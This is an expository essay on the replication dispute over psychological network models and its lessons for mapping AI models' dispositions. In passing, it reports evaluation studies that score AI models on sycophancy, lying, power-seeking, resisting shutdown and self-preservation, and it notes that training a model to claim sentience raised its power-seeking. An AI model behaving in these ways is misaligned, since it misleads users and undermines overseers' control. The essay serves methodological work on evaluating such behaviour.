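# What the replication problems of psychological network models teach about mapping the dispositions of AI models

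## What is a network of traits, and what would one of AI models be?

A psychological network is a diagram of the statistical associations among a set of measured characteristics. Each characteristic, such as a symptom of depression, a personality trait or a single question from a questionnaire, appears as a point called a node. A line between two nodes, called an edge, means that the two characteristics are still associated across people when all the other characteristics in the diagram are held constant. Psychologists began to estimate such networks from data around 2010, at first for mental disorders and soon for personality, attitudes and health behaviour.

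Researchers who evaluate AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a similar question. These models differ in their dispositions, or stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across prompts. Some flatter their users more than others do (sycophancy), some lie more readily, and some seek more resources or influence than a task requires (power-seeking). Developers would like to know whether these tendencies occur together. If they do, an inexpensive test for one could help detect another, and training that reduces one might increase another. Psychological networks are an obvious tool for studying this, but researchers have long disputed whether their edges replicate in new samples and what an edge means.

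### The theory behind the networks

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists explained correlations between measurements by a hidden common cause. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, trace this practice to Charles Spearman, who reported in 1904 that people's scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively. Spearman later attributed the pattern to one unobserved ability, general intelligence. Personality researchers adopted the same form of explanation, in which a person is punctual, tidy and hard-working because of a high level of one underlying trait, conscientiousness. Statisticians call such an unobserved variable a common factor.

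Psychiatry took its version from infectious disease. Fever, white patches in the throat and pain on swallowing occur together because a *Streptococcus* bacterium causes all three, so killing the bacterium gets rid of them all. If depression works the same way, then sleeplessness and hopelessness are both effects of one disease. Borsboom, Deserno and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Network analysis of multivariate data in psychological science* and point out that researchers have searched for a century without finding biological markers of the diseases supposed to cause mental disorders.

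The alternative came from intelligence research. Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that if abilities help one another grow during a child's development, they would produce the same all-positive correlations without any general intelligence behind them. Denny Borsboom applied the idea to mental disorders in 2008. On this view, symptoms affect each other. *Mental disorders as networks of problems* gives the easily imagined example of a depressed patient whose fatigue leads to insomnia and then to concentration problems. Some chains form loops. In an example from *Perceived Causal Networks*, poor sleep takes away a person's pleasure in things, which leads to feelings of worthlessness, which in turn disturb sleep. Such a loop could keep a depression going long after the event that triggered it.

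*The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* sets out two separate claims. The first is that symptoms cause one another, and the second is that their interaction is the disorder, with nothing further underlying it. Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017), in *Commentary: A network theory of mental disorders*, describe the second claim as a relation of parts to a whole, in which insomnia is part of depression rather than an effect of it, just as a wheel is part of a car. The first claim initially had little support. Proponents argued that it makes sense for insomnia to cause fatigue, but critics could reply that plausibility is a poor test of causation.

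Personality researchers also had a statistical reason to try networks. They usually summarise questionnaire answers by five broad factors, the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). But single questions often belong to several factors, or remain correlated with each other after the factors are accounted for. The remaining correlation may come from overlapping wording or from a direct relation between the characteristics themselves. Borsboom and colleagues give a motivational example, in which being conscientious is partly a means to an end such as getting tasks done. They reanalysed answers from 432 people who had rated themselves on 30 adjectives for conscientiousness ("precise", "lazy", "prudent") and on nine goals, among them complying with rules, being safe and doing things well. A factor analysis would estimate how many hidden traits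 underlie the 39 items. They instead used network analysis to find which goals connect to which parts of conscientiousness.

### From a table of scores to a line between two traits

Every such analysis starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item or trait. An item is one question, scenario or task. In the conscientiousness study, the table had 432 rows and 39 columns. The standard methods assume that the rows are independent, which is reasonable if the respondents are strangers but less so if they are siblings.

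The simplest way to link two columns is to correlate them, but plain correlations produce too many links. *Network analysis* (Hevey, 2018) gives the example of coffee and cancer, which may correlate only because smokers drink more coffee. Psychologists therefore mostly use the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two columns after controlling for all the others. This removes the link between coffee and cancer only if smoking is one of the columns.

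The partial correlations of a whole table can be read off one matrix. Take the covariance matrix of the columns (or the correlation matrix, which gives the same answer), invert it, and call the result K. The partial correlation between variables i and j is then

−K_ij / √(K_ii × K_jj).

Suppose three traits all correlate with each other at 0.5. Their correlation matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else, and its inverse has 1.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Each partial correlation is therefore 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1.5), or about 0.33. This is a third smaller than the original correlation because part of what any two traits share is also shared with the third.

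If the correlation between the first and third traits falls to 0.25 while the other two stay at 0.5, the entry of K for that pair becomes exactly zero. A correlation of 0.25 is what one would expect if the second trait were the only connection between them (0.5 × 0.5), so the network has two edges of 0.45 and no edge between those two traits. *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, for data that follow a multivariate normal distribution, a zero in K means that the two variables are independent given all the others. A network of partial correlations among continuous variables is called a Gaussian graphical model.

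An edge also depends on which other traits are in the table. With ten traits that all correlate at 0.5, the formula gives partial correlations of 0.10 instead of 0.33, even though the correlation between each pair hasn't changed. Adding or dropping traits changes the remaining edges, so networks that contain different traits are hard to compare.

For yes-or-no variables, such as whether a patient has a symptom, the corresponding network is the Ising model, which psychologists took from the physics of magnets. Each node has a baseline tendency to be "on", and each neighbour that is on raises or lowers the log-odds that the node is on by a fixed amount, which is the weight of the edge between them. An AI model that passes or fails each test scenario would produce data of this type.

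In a finite sample hardly any partial correlation is exactly zero, so an unfiltered network would have an edge, drawn as a line, between almost every pair of nodes. The usual remedy is regularisation, which penalises the total size of the edges. This shrinks all of them and sets the weak ones to exactly zero, and a higher penalty leaves fewer edges. The standard procedure in psychology, EBICglasso, picks the penalty by a criterion that balances fit against the number of edges. In simulations at sample sizes typical of psychology, *Adaptive Regularization via Extreme Value Distributions for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2026) found that EBICglasso made edges too weak and still included false ones. A missing edge is also hard to interpret, because it may be truly absent or there may be too little data to detect it.

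Centrality measures how strongly a node connects to the rest of the network. The most common version, strength, adds up the absolute weights of a node's edges. In the three-trait chain above, the middle trait has a strength of 0.89 and the outer two have 0.45 each. Two other versions, closeness and betweenness, come from social network research and use the shortest paths between nodes, treating associations as distances. Clinical researchers hoped that the most central symptom would be the best to treat. *GGMNIRA as a Gaussian Graphical Model Extension of the NodeIdentifyR Algorithm* (2026) reviews the doubts that followed, including that closeness and betweenness often change from one sample to the next.

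### Three things to do with a network

Researchers use networks to describe, predict and suggest causes, and they do not always say which. The conscientiousness data can be used for all three purposes.

As a description, the network was more detailed than a single trait score. When conscientiousness was one node, it had no edge to the goal of personal realization. After Borsboom and colleagues split the trait into three facets, the goal had a positive edge to industriousness and negative edges to orderliness and impulse control. These positive and negative associations had cancelled out in the total score. This description is right if the same pattern holds in the population from which the 432 people came.

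Prediction is tested differently, by how well the network forecasts answers that were not used to estimate it. This test does not depend on why the variables go together. The researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the sample and predicted each goal from the personality nodes and the other goals. For the goal of complying with rules, the network with the overall trait score explained 46% of the variance, the one with three facets 48%, and the one with 30 adjectives 52%. But for the goal of avoiding or managing things one does not care about, the network with 30 adjectives did slightly worse than the one with the overall score (30% against 31%).

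Reading a network causally goes furthest beyond the data. Doing things well and avoiding mistakes was the most central goal in all three versions of the network, and the researchers speculated that people pursue it as a means to other goals, such as having control. If so, changing that goal should change the others. The table cannot show whether it would, because nobody tried changing any of the goals. Borsboom and colleagues present networks as a source of causal hypotheses for experiments to test. According to Marsman and Rhemtulla, researchers at first went further, reading missing edges as missing causal links and strong edges as potentially causal ones.

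The distinction matters at least as much for AI models. Suppose that sycophantic models also tend to seek power. An evaluator who wants to screen many models at low cost can test for sycophancy to find those more likely to seek power, even if both tendencies come from a third source, such as careless training. But if they do, a developer can't rely on training against sycophancy to reduce power-seeking.

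### AI models as respondents

In the AI version of a trait network, each row of data is an AI model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, review a field that already gives psychological tests to AI models. They use "trait" to mean a systematic pattern in an AI model's responses, and they make no claim about an inner state behind it. This definition is enough for a network, which needs only scores that vary from one AI model to another.

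The columns can be single items or trait scores that average many items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, treats the response matrix as the common form of all benchmarks (standard sets of test items) and lists the sizes of dozens of them. These matrices have far more columns than rows, the reverse of what psychologists are used to. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, has 48 rows, one for each AI model, and 12,257 columns, one for each question. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 7 rows and 58,492 columns. Researchers must also decide what counts as a row. When an AI model works as an agent, with software around it that supplies tools and corrects errors, the score describes the model and software together. The tables also have gaps that depend on when models and benchmarks were released, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) shows for tests of capability. Evaluators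 no longer run old benchmarks on new AI models, and new benchmarks did not exist when the old models came out.

Suppose someone had filled such a table with scores for honesty, sycophancy, power-seeking and twenty other dispositions. An edge between sycophancy and power-seeking would mean that among AI models with equal scores on everything else, the more sycophantic ones tend to seek more power (or less, if the edge is negative). The edge describes differences *between* AI models, not what would happen inside any one of them if its sycophancy rose. Psychologists face the same problem with people, because the structure of differences between individuals need not match the processes within an individual. With AI models, however, researchers can study those internal processes by experiment, altering one disposition in a single model and measuring the rest. Existing maps of AI dispositions therefore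 fall into two families.

### Maps across many AI models

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) is the map closest in subject to the missing network. It tested 24 AI models from nine providers on 904 scenarios in which good behaviour has a downside. In one, a user claims expert credentials and pushes the AI model to withdraw a correct criticism. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 24, graded each conversation from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50 scenarios, its grades correlated at 0.84 with the average of human raters, and Petrova and Burden found negligible bias in its grading of Claude models. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours, from sycophancy to resisting shutdown. AI models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, except for self-preservation, on which they tended to do worse. Petrova and Burden concluded that alignment, like general intelligence, behaves as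 one broad factor.

That is a factor analysis of correlations and uses no partial correlations. The formula above cannot be applied directly to the scores, because with 24 rows and 37 columns the covariance matrix has no inverse, so K does not exist without regularisation or some other extra assumption. Even if K could be estimated, a strong general factor would appear as hundreds of edges too weak to tell from noise. If 37 behaviours all correlated at 0.5, for example, each partial correlation would be about 0.03.

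In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 AI models 45 questionnaires written for people. They then looked for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between AI models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute size. It partly reflects how readily an AI model endorses statements about having feelings and a body. If each questionnaire became a node in a network, "empathy" and "mindfulness" could therefore share a thick edge because both contain statements about inner experience, which some AI models endorse and others don't. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reaches the harsher conclusion that 56 AI models given a 300-item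 Big Five questionnaire differed mainly in response bias and very little in the traits.

Much larger tables exist for capabilities. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 AI models from a public leaderboard. It compared six arrangements of hidden factors and favoured one with a general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Under every arrangement, some items still correlated beyond what the factors could explain. Leftover correlations of this kind led personality researchers to try networks, so there is some reason to expect that a network would find structure that a factor analysis misses. But the table contains less independent evidence than its size suggests, because many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few original AI models.

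### Maps made by altering one AI model

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, made the most systematic map of the second family. They chose 24 traits and pushed an AI model towards each in turn, using one of four methods: an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, further training on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. They then scored the altered AI model on all 24 traits. Spillover is the change in the traits they had not targeted. They tested three AI models, with up to four methods for each, and produced a set of tables with a row for each trait altered and a column for each trait measured. They found, for example, that an AI model trained to claim sentience often becomes more power-seeking.

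Even if this table were drawn as a network with arrows, its entries would differ from the edges of a partial correlation network in two ways. First, the entries have a direction, so the effect of sycophancy on honesty can differ from the effect of honesty on sycophancy, while a partial correlation is the same in both directions. Second, a spillover is a total effect, which includes the indirect effects that a partial correlation network is meant to exclude. If training for sentience claims raised self-preservation, and that in turn raised power-seeking, the whole change in power-seeking would appear in the entry for sentience claims and power-seeking.

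Other researchers change an AI model's internal activity while it writes, without training it. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) raised or lowered each Big Five trait in ten graded steps and recorded how much the other four changed with it.

*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which Borsboom co-wrote, comes closest to the original theory. The researchers located twelve features inside AI models that correspond to symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. Each AI model then answered 30 questions over 50 rounds, seeing only its previous answers to the other 29 each time. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially raised one feature. Related features rose too, and many stayed up after the intervention ended, much as the theory's feedback loops would predict. The features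 formed one cluster for depression and another for mania. Another possible explanation is that words for guilt and low mood often appear together in human writing, so an AI model given its own gloomy answers will produce more of them. The researchers argue that this explanation either complements their own or fits the data less well. Their network describes how features influence each other from round to round inside a single AI model, and does not compare AI models with one another.

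### The missing network

*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) applied the standard psychological procedure, including EBICglasso, to answers from AI models. Five AI models each filled in a 44-item questionnaire on study habits as 1,000 invented students. After data cleaning, between 606 and 984 students remained per AI model, and the study estimated a separate network for each model. The nodes were five aspects of learning, such as self-efficacy and test anxiety. Because each row of data is a character that an AI model played, the edges show how that model represents the relationships between students' traits and reveal little about its own dispositions. The amount of variation also depended on which AI model played the students. On a seven-point scale, the answers of GPT-4o's students had standard deviations of around 0.6, and those of Gemini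 2 Flash's students around 1.7.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a network of partial correlations with AI models as the rows and their dispositions as the nodes. The lessons of the psychological dispute therefore apply, to varying degrees, to related studies that already exist and to future networks. A factor analysis of 24 AI models uses the same table that a network would, so too few rows or misnamed columns damage both. A spillover experiment gives better evidence of causation, because the experimenter knows which trait was deliberately changed, but it also needs scores that measure the traits they are named after.

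Someone may soon estimate a first network of AI dispositions. It would take little extra work, because the estimation software is free and Petrova and Burden have released their benchmark to the public. Psychology was in much the same position around 2012, when packages for estimating and drawing networks had just appeared. Applied researchers produced a great many networks within a few years, well before there were good methods for measuring how uncertain the edges were.

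## Did psychological networks fail to replicate?

In October 2017 the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* published two opposite answers to this question, based on the same data. The debate continued in other journals until 2021. Some of it concerned statistical details, but most of it was about which features of a network must reappear in a new sample for the network to count as replicated. One side looked at the overall pattern of edges, and the other at the particular edges that researchers pick out and interpret.

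### One pair of surveys, two verdicts

In *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017) compared symptom networks from an American and an Australian survey with very similar methods. The American survey had supplied the data for two founding papers of the network approach. Interviewers in each survey had asked more than 8,000 people about symptoms of major depression and generalised anxiety. Forbes and colleagues estimated four kinds of network in each survey, including the Ising model, and checked which features of one country's network also appeared in the other's. They also split each survey randomly in half ten times and compared the halves.

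In the Ising networks, 13–14% of the edges failed to replicate, but among edges that join a symptom of depression to a symptom of anxiety, 47% failed. These bridging edges are central to how network theorists explain why many patients have both disorders. They propose that symptoms of one disorder set off symptoms of the other, as when worry leads to sleeplessness. If the bridges differ from one survey to the next, the networks give that explanation little support. Forbes and colleagues concluded that popular methods of network analysis produce unreliable results.

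In *False alarm?*, Borsboom, Fried and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same two surveys. They correlated the edge weights from one country with those from the other, found values above 0.95, and called the networks nearly identical.

Both results can be true of the same two networks. In an invented example with 20 pairs of symptoms, five pairs have a strong edge, of weight 1, in both surveys. Five have a weak edge, of weight 0.1, in the first survey only, five have one in the second only, and five have no edge in either. Half of the first survey's edges (five of ten) fail to replicate, but the two lists of 20 weights correlate at 0.99. The correlation depends almost entirely on the strong edges, whereas the count of failed edges includes weak and strong edges equally. Regularisation makes the count harsher, because an edge that lands just above the cut-off in one sample and just below it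 in the next counts as a complete failure.

Which measure is better depends on how the network is used. Predictions of people's answers change little when weak edges appear in one sample but not another. But a claim that a particular symptom links depression to anxiety relies on one edge, often a weak one, and a correlation of 0.95 across all the edges does not show that this one replicates. Forbes and colleagues set out to test the features that published papers interpret, so the count was the more relevant measure, even if "limited replicability" was too sweeping a description of networks whose strong edges nearly all replicated.

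Borsboom and colleagues also objected that the critics had departed from the usual estimation routine for one kind of network and had wrongly expected different kinds to agree with one another. Their more interesting objection concerned the interviews. Surveys of this type begin with a few screening questions, and interviewers skip the remaining symptoms for anyone who answers no. Analysts then fill the gaps with zeros. If interviewers skip two symptoms for 80% of respondents, and each symptom occurs in half of the other 20%, independently of the other, the added zeros make the two symptoms correlate at 0.44 across the whole sample.

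This problem weakens both sides' case because it is a reason to distrust both the edges and the agreement between the surveys. Two interviews with the same skip rule will produce the same false correlations. A table of AI models' scores could just as easily have this fault. If evaluators scored refusals as zeros, a few AI models that refuse most sensitive questions would create correlations among all the items they refused.

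### Could chance produce the same edges?

Steinley, Hoffman, Brusco and Sher (2017) joined the exchange with a different test. They used one of the two surveys to generate 1,000 random tables of zeros and ones, each with the same row and column totals as the real table. This kept the number of symptoms per respondent and the number of sufferers per symptom fixed, but otherwise randomized who had which symptom. They estimated a network from each random table and, for each edge, found the range containing the middle 99% of the random values. They called a real edge "uninteresting" if it fell inside that range. Many did, and they concluded that much of the network was indistinguishable from chance.

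The method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to test whether two bird species share islands more often than expected by chance. Some overlap is unremarkable, because common species live on many islands and large islands have room for many species. The method controls for both effects by holding fixed the number of islands each species lives on and the number of species on each island.

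Sacha Epskamp and colleagues objected, in *Investigating the Utility of Fixed-margin Sampling in Network Psychometrics* (2018), that the row totals mean something different when the rows are people. Ecologists treat the size of an island as a nuisance, but a theory of mental disorder should explain the number of symptoms a person has. Survey data contain many people with no symptoms and some with many, and a random table that preserves those totals also preserves the tendency of symptoms to occur together. Such a table follows the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory (a family of statistical models relating the chance of a given answer to a respondent's unobserved trait and the item's properties). Under this model, the chance that someone reports a symptom depends only on that person's level of a single trait and on how hard the symptom is to endorse. Suicidal thoughts,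 for example, are harder to endorse than poor sleep.

The Rasch model is statistically equivalent to an Ising model in which all nodes are connected with the same weight. A network full of real edges can therefore look like chance on the fixed-totals test. Epskamp and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. The standard estimation method drew almost no edges between unrelated symptoms. When all nodes were connected by equal edges, it found them once the sample was large enough, but the fixed-totals test classed them as uninteresting at every sample size. In the real survey, 65% of the edges fell outside the random range, which they considered fairly high.

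The critics answered that yes-or-no data force symptoms onto a single dimension, and that networks have to be interpreted with this in mind. That is a fair point, but it differs from the claim that the edges are noise. In the simulations, the test was highly likely to find pairs of items that go together more than one general trait would predict. That would be useful for mapping AI dispositions, since Petrova and Burden found one broad alignment factor across most of the behaviours they tested.

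### How uncertain is an edge?

By 2017 network researchers had begun to build tools for measuring sampling error, the variation in estimates that comes from studying only a sample of people. Epskamp, Borsboom and Fried (2017), in *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy*, showed why such tools were necessary. They simulated 500 people from a network in which eight nodes form a ring and each node has equally strong edges to its two neighbours, so all eight are equally central. The network they estimated from these data looked much like the true one, but its nodes differed in centrality. A researcher who had only the estimate could easily have concluded that one or two nodes were the most important.

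Their free software package, bootnet, measures the uncertainty of edges by bootstrapping. It draws rows from the original table, with replacement, to make a new table of the same size, so some respondents appear several times and others not at all. It then estimates the network from the new table and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. An edge's bootstrapped interval is the range containing the middle 95% of its values across the repetitions.

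Epskamp and colleagues tried this on 359 women with full or partial post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The network of 17 symptoms had 78 of 136 possible edges. Most of the intervals were wide, and only three edges were clearly stronger than all the others, including the one between being jumpy and being over-alert. The program can also test whether two edges differ in strength, but a network of 20 nodes allows 17,955 such tests. The program doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, so some differences will appear significant by chance.

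Bootstrapped centrality scores are biased, so centrality needs a separate procedure. The program drops a share of the respondents at random, estimates the network from the rest, and correlates the new centrality scores with the original ones. The correlation stability coefficient, or CS, is the largest share of respondents that can be dropped with a 95% chance that the two sets of scores still correlate at 0.7 or higher. Epskamp and colleagues advise against interpreting differences in centrality if CS is below 0.25 and prefer it to be above 0.5, though they call both limits somewhat arbitrary.

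In the PTSD data, CS was 0.44 for strength and only 0.05 for closeness and betweenness. Even strength did not separate the nodes well. Upsetting thoughts had the highest strength, but the interval for the difference in strength between it and being jumpy ran from −0.20 to 0.35, so it is unclear which of the two was stronger. In the simulated ring, CS for strength was 0.08. This low value is correct because the eight nodes are equally central and have no true order to recover. CS can therefore be very low even when the estimated edges are close to their true values.

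A third tool, the Network Comparison Test, measures how far the networks from two samples differ, for example by the largest gap between two corresponding edges. It then pools the respondents, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the gap between those groups' networks. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of them with a gap at least as large as the original one. If random groups often differ as much as the two samples did, sampling error alone could explain the difference, but this does not show that the networks are the same. In small samples the random gaps are also large, so the test will miss real differences.

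### Four samples of trauma patients

Fried and colleagues (2018) compared networks of 16 PTSD symptoms across four groups of patients who differed in background and type of trauma, which made this a harder test than comparing two matched surveys. Between pairs of groups, edge weights correlated at 0.62 to 0.74 and centrality scores at 0.63 to 0.75.

These figures depend partly on the estimation method. Fried and colleagues estimated the four networks jointly, with a procedure that penalised differences between the groups as well as the size of the edges. This makes each network more accurate if the groups share most of their structure, but it also pulls the networks towards one another, so some of their similarity comes from the procedure. When Forbes and colleagues later estimated the same four networks separately, the correlations fell to between 0.42 and 0.54, and 39–49% of the edges did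 not replicate.

The lower figures, which come from estimating each network separately, are also inaccurate, because sampling error in each network reduces the correlation between them even if the underlying networks are identical. The true similarity could therefore be higher than these figures suggest, and neither set of figures gives it directly.

*Robustness and replicability of psychopathology networks* (Borsboom, Robinaugh and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes replication, which uses a new sample from the same population, from generalisation to a different population. When an edge appears in a community sample but not among patients, it is hard to tell whether the edge arose by chance in the community sample or the two populations differ.

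### The same people a week later

Forbes and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by testing the same people twice, in *Quantifying the reliability and replicability of psychopathology network characteristics*, published online in 2019. The 403 participants rated 16 symptoms of depression and anxiety, then did so again a week later, too soon for most people's condition to have changed much. Of the 78 edges in the first week's network, 55 (70.5%) appeared in the second week's network with the same sign, and four appeared with the opposite sign. The Network Comparison Test nevertheless found no significant difference between the two weeks. Forbes and colleagues took this as a fault in the test, because the networks had "a multitude of differences".

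Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020) replied in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics* that any two estimates differ, and that the question is whether they differ by more than sampling error. In their example, two groups of 30 people have average neuroticism scores of 0.24 and 0.28, with standard deviations slightly above 1. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.3, so nobody would conclude that one group is more neurotic. Forbes and colleagues had applied this reasoning to the plain correlations between symptoms, but not to the edges. They accepted the correlations as equal in the two weeks because a test found no significant difference (p = 0.67).

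The two sides also disagreed about what the software had shown. Forbes and colleagues wrote that the available checks tended to present the networks as accurately estimated. But they had themselves reported a correlation stability coefficient (CS) of 0.13 in both weeks, which means that one could drop only about 50 of the 403 people before the order of centrality became unstable. By the published guideline, nobody should have interpreted that order.

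Forbes and colleagues had also counted an edge as accurate if its bootstrapped interval excluded zero. By that rule, an edge with an interval from 0.1 to 0.8 is accurate, although it could be anything from weak to very strong. The developers of bootnet had warned against using the intervals this way, because regularisation pulls edges towards zero, so testing them against zero misses many real ones. Fried and colleagues had the stronger argument on both points.

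Forbes and colleagues had assumed that 403 people were enough for the comparison test to detect a difference between the networks. Fried and colleagues pointed out that the simulations behind this assumption used continuous scores from independent samples, whereas these data were coarse ratings from the same people at two times. Nobody knew how much power the test had on such data, so its result does not show that the test is faulty and is only weak evidence that the networks were the same.

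### Better correlations, and which edges they helped

Fried and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the type of correlation used to calculate the networks. Participants had rated each symptom from 0 to 4, and most ratings were low, with an average of 0.86. Forbes and colleagues had used polychoric correlations, which treat each rating as a rounded version of a continuous, normally distributed quantity. These correlations become biased when some combinations of answers rarely occur, as with rare symptoms in a small sample. Spearman correlations use only the rank order of the answers and are more stable in this situation. When Fried and colleagues re-estimated the networks with Spearman correlations, more edges replicated and none changed sign.

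| Comparison of the first week with the second | Polychoric correlations | Spearman correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that returned with the same sign | 55 of 78 (70.5%) | 65 of 80 (81.3%) |
| Edges that changed sign | 4 | 0 |
| Missing edges that were missing again | 23 of 42 (54.8%) | 28 of 40 (70.0%) |
| Edges between depression and anxiety that returned with the same sign | 23 of 41 (56.1%) | 23 of 34 (67.6%) |

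In the last row, 23 bridging edges replicated with either kind of correlation. The percentage rose because the Spearman network for the first week left out seven bridging edges. That is an improvement if those seven were false, but the ten additional edges that replicated all lay within depression or within anxiety. About a third of the bridging edges, which had been the weak point in 2017, still failed to replicate after one week in the same people.

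Forbes and colleagues had used a conventional method. In the PTSD example by Epskamp and colleagues, the software detects that the answers are ratings and computes polychoric correlations automatically. In the same tutorial, they advise that researchers can trust the sign of a regularised edge however wide its interval, but in Forbes's data four edges changed sign within a week. A later tutorial recommended checking the result against Spearman correlations, but a researcher who kept the default settings would have drawn the less stable network.

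### How many edges should come back?

A figure such as 70% or 81% means little unless we know what figure to expect when nothing has changed. Fried and colleagues said they knew of no simulation study on this, and they added a function to bootnet that lets researchers run such simulations for their own sample size and number of nodes.

A method's power, the probability that it detects a true edge, sets an upper benchmark for the replication rate. Suppose the true network is the same in both weeks, and the method detects each true edge 75% of the time and never draws a false one. On average, 75% of the first week's edges will then reappear in the second week, and the missing quarter will not be evidence against the network.

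The number of edges gives a lower benchmark, which is the replication rate expected by chance. Sixteen symptoms form 120 pairs, and about 78 of those pairs had an edge in the second week. If those edges had been placed at random, about 65% of the first week's edges would have reappeared, ignoring signs. On this measure, the polychoric networks reached 76% (59 of 78, including the four that changed sign) and the Spearman networks 81%. Both rates are above chance, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest. Dense networks score well on this measure partly because they have so many edges, so comparisons of replication rates between studies need to account for density.

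Fried and colleagues also argued that failed replications cannot discredit a statistical method. Many psychology findings that failed to replicate had relied on t-tests, and nobody blames the t-test. Showing whether a method works requires mathematical proof or simulations in which the true answer is known. This argument is correct about the mathematics. But the critics also objected to using the method on a few hundred people with skewed answers, and data from such samples are relevant to that objection.

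Some simulation results also counted against the defenders. In 2018 Borsboom and colleagues described the standard methods as conservative, more likely to omit a true edge than to include a false one. Two years later Fried and colleagues cited newer simulations in which regularisation produced more false edges than previously known when the true network had many edges. They suggested considering unregularised methods in some circumstances.

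The defenders' main argument is the title of a 2021 paper by Jones, Williams and McNally, *Sampling Variability Is Not Nonreplication*, which supported it with a Bayesian reanalysis. *On Unreplicable Inferences in Psychopathology Symptom Networks* (Forbes, Wright and colleagues, 2021) answered that if inferences about the relationships between symptoms do not replicate, that fundamentally undermines the networks' usefulness.

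The statistical objections do not change that answer. If sampling error can remove a fifth of the edges within a week, a clinician with one sample cannot tell which fifth. Researchers who know that the cause is sampling error can collect more data or draw more cautious conclusions, but this does not make the conclusions others have already drawn from single edges more reliable. *Quantifying and addressing the impact of measurement error in network models* (de Ron, Robinaugh and colleagues, 2022) found in simulations that measurement error adds to the problem.

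### What returned and what did not

The two camps agreed about the facts more than their papers' titles suggest. In 2018, Borsboom and colleagues wrote that network structure was typically consistent across studies but that more detailed inferences had produced mixed results. The centrality of symptoms varied between PTSD networks. Researchers had reported that the networks of adults whose depression persisted differed in density from those of adults who recovered, but a study of adolescents did not fully reproduce this difference.

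Funkhouser and colleagues (2020) found much the same in five samples, using scales with several questions per symptom instead of single questions. On average, each pair of networks they compared shared about 80% of edges. The most central symptom in every network was a general low mood, which they call dysphoria, but few other symptoms had the same rank across networks.

This pattern has a statistical explanation. A correlation between two whole networks averages over a hundred or more pairs of nodes, so errors in single edges largely cancel out, and the few strong edges dominate the result. A claim about one edge doesn't benefit from this averaging. Centrality ranks are even less reliable when nodes have similar scores, because each score adds up the errors of many edges and a small change can reverse the order.

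A first network of AI dispositions would probably show the same mixture. It should probably recover the strongest edges and the broad groups, such as several kinds of dishonesty that go together, well before it could reliably rank dispositions by how central they are. The edge between sycophancy and power-seeking is a harder case because it would connect two different groups of behaviours, as bridging edges do between depression and anxiety. Of those bridging edges, 47% failed to replicate between surveys of more than 8,000 people each, a far larger sample than the 24 AI models Petrova and Burden had.

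## How much data does an edge need, and are there enough AI models?

A replication study shows how many edges fail in a second sample, but most researchers have only one sample and want to know which of its edges to believe. In *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks*, Huth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 papers and calculated, for each possible edge, how strongly the original data supported its presence or absence. The evidence was inconclusive for a third of the edges, weak for about half, and strong for fewer than 20%.

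### Evidence for an edge and evidence against one

The inclusion Bayes factor measures the evidence for an edge. It is the ratio between how well the data fit networks with the edge and how well they fit networks without it. For example, a network of sycophancy, dishonesty and power-seeking has three possible edges. Each can be present or absent, so there are eight possible networks, and four of them contain the edge between sycophancy and power-seeking. If all eight are equally likely at the start, the odds on that edge are even. The data then change the probability of each network. If the four networks with the edge now have a combined probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, so the inclusion Bayes factor is 4. If their combined probability is 0.05, the factor is about 1/19, which is evidence that the edge is absent.

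The calculation averages over all possible networks because the evidence for one edge depends on which other edges are present. Ten nodes can form about 35 trillion networks, so the software samples the more probable ones instead of listing them all.

Huth and colleagues counted values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. They called the evidence weak for values from 3 to 10 or from 1/10 to 1/3, and strong for values above 10 or below 1/10. These limits are conventions, and the labels vary. *Network analysis of Alcohol, Smoking and Substance Involvement Screening Test (ASSIST) 3.1*, an applied study of questions about drug use, describes the range from 3 to 10 as "moderate" evidence. That label would make the result for the whole literature sound milder.

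An ordinary network diagram leaves the same blank space for an edge with a factor of 1 and an edge with a factor of 1/19. A common approximation shows how different the two cases are. For two traits on their own, with an observed correlation r among N respondents, the Bayes factor is roughly

(1 − r²)^(−N/2) / √N.

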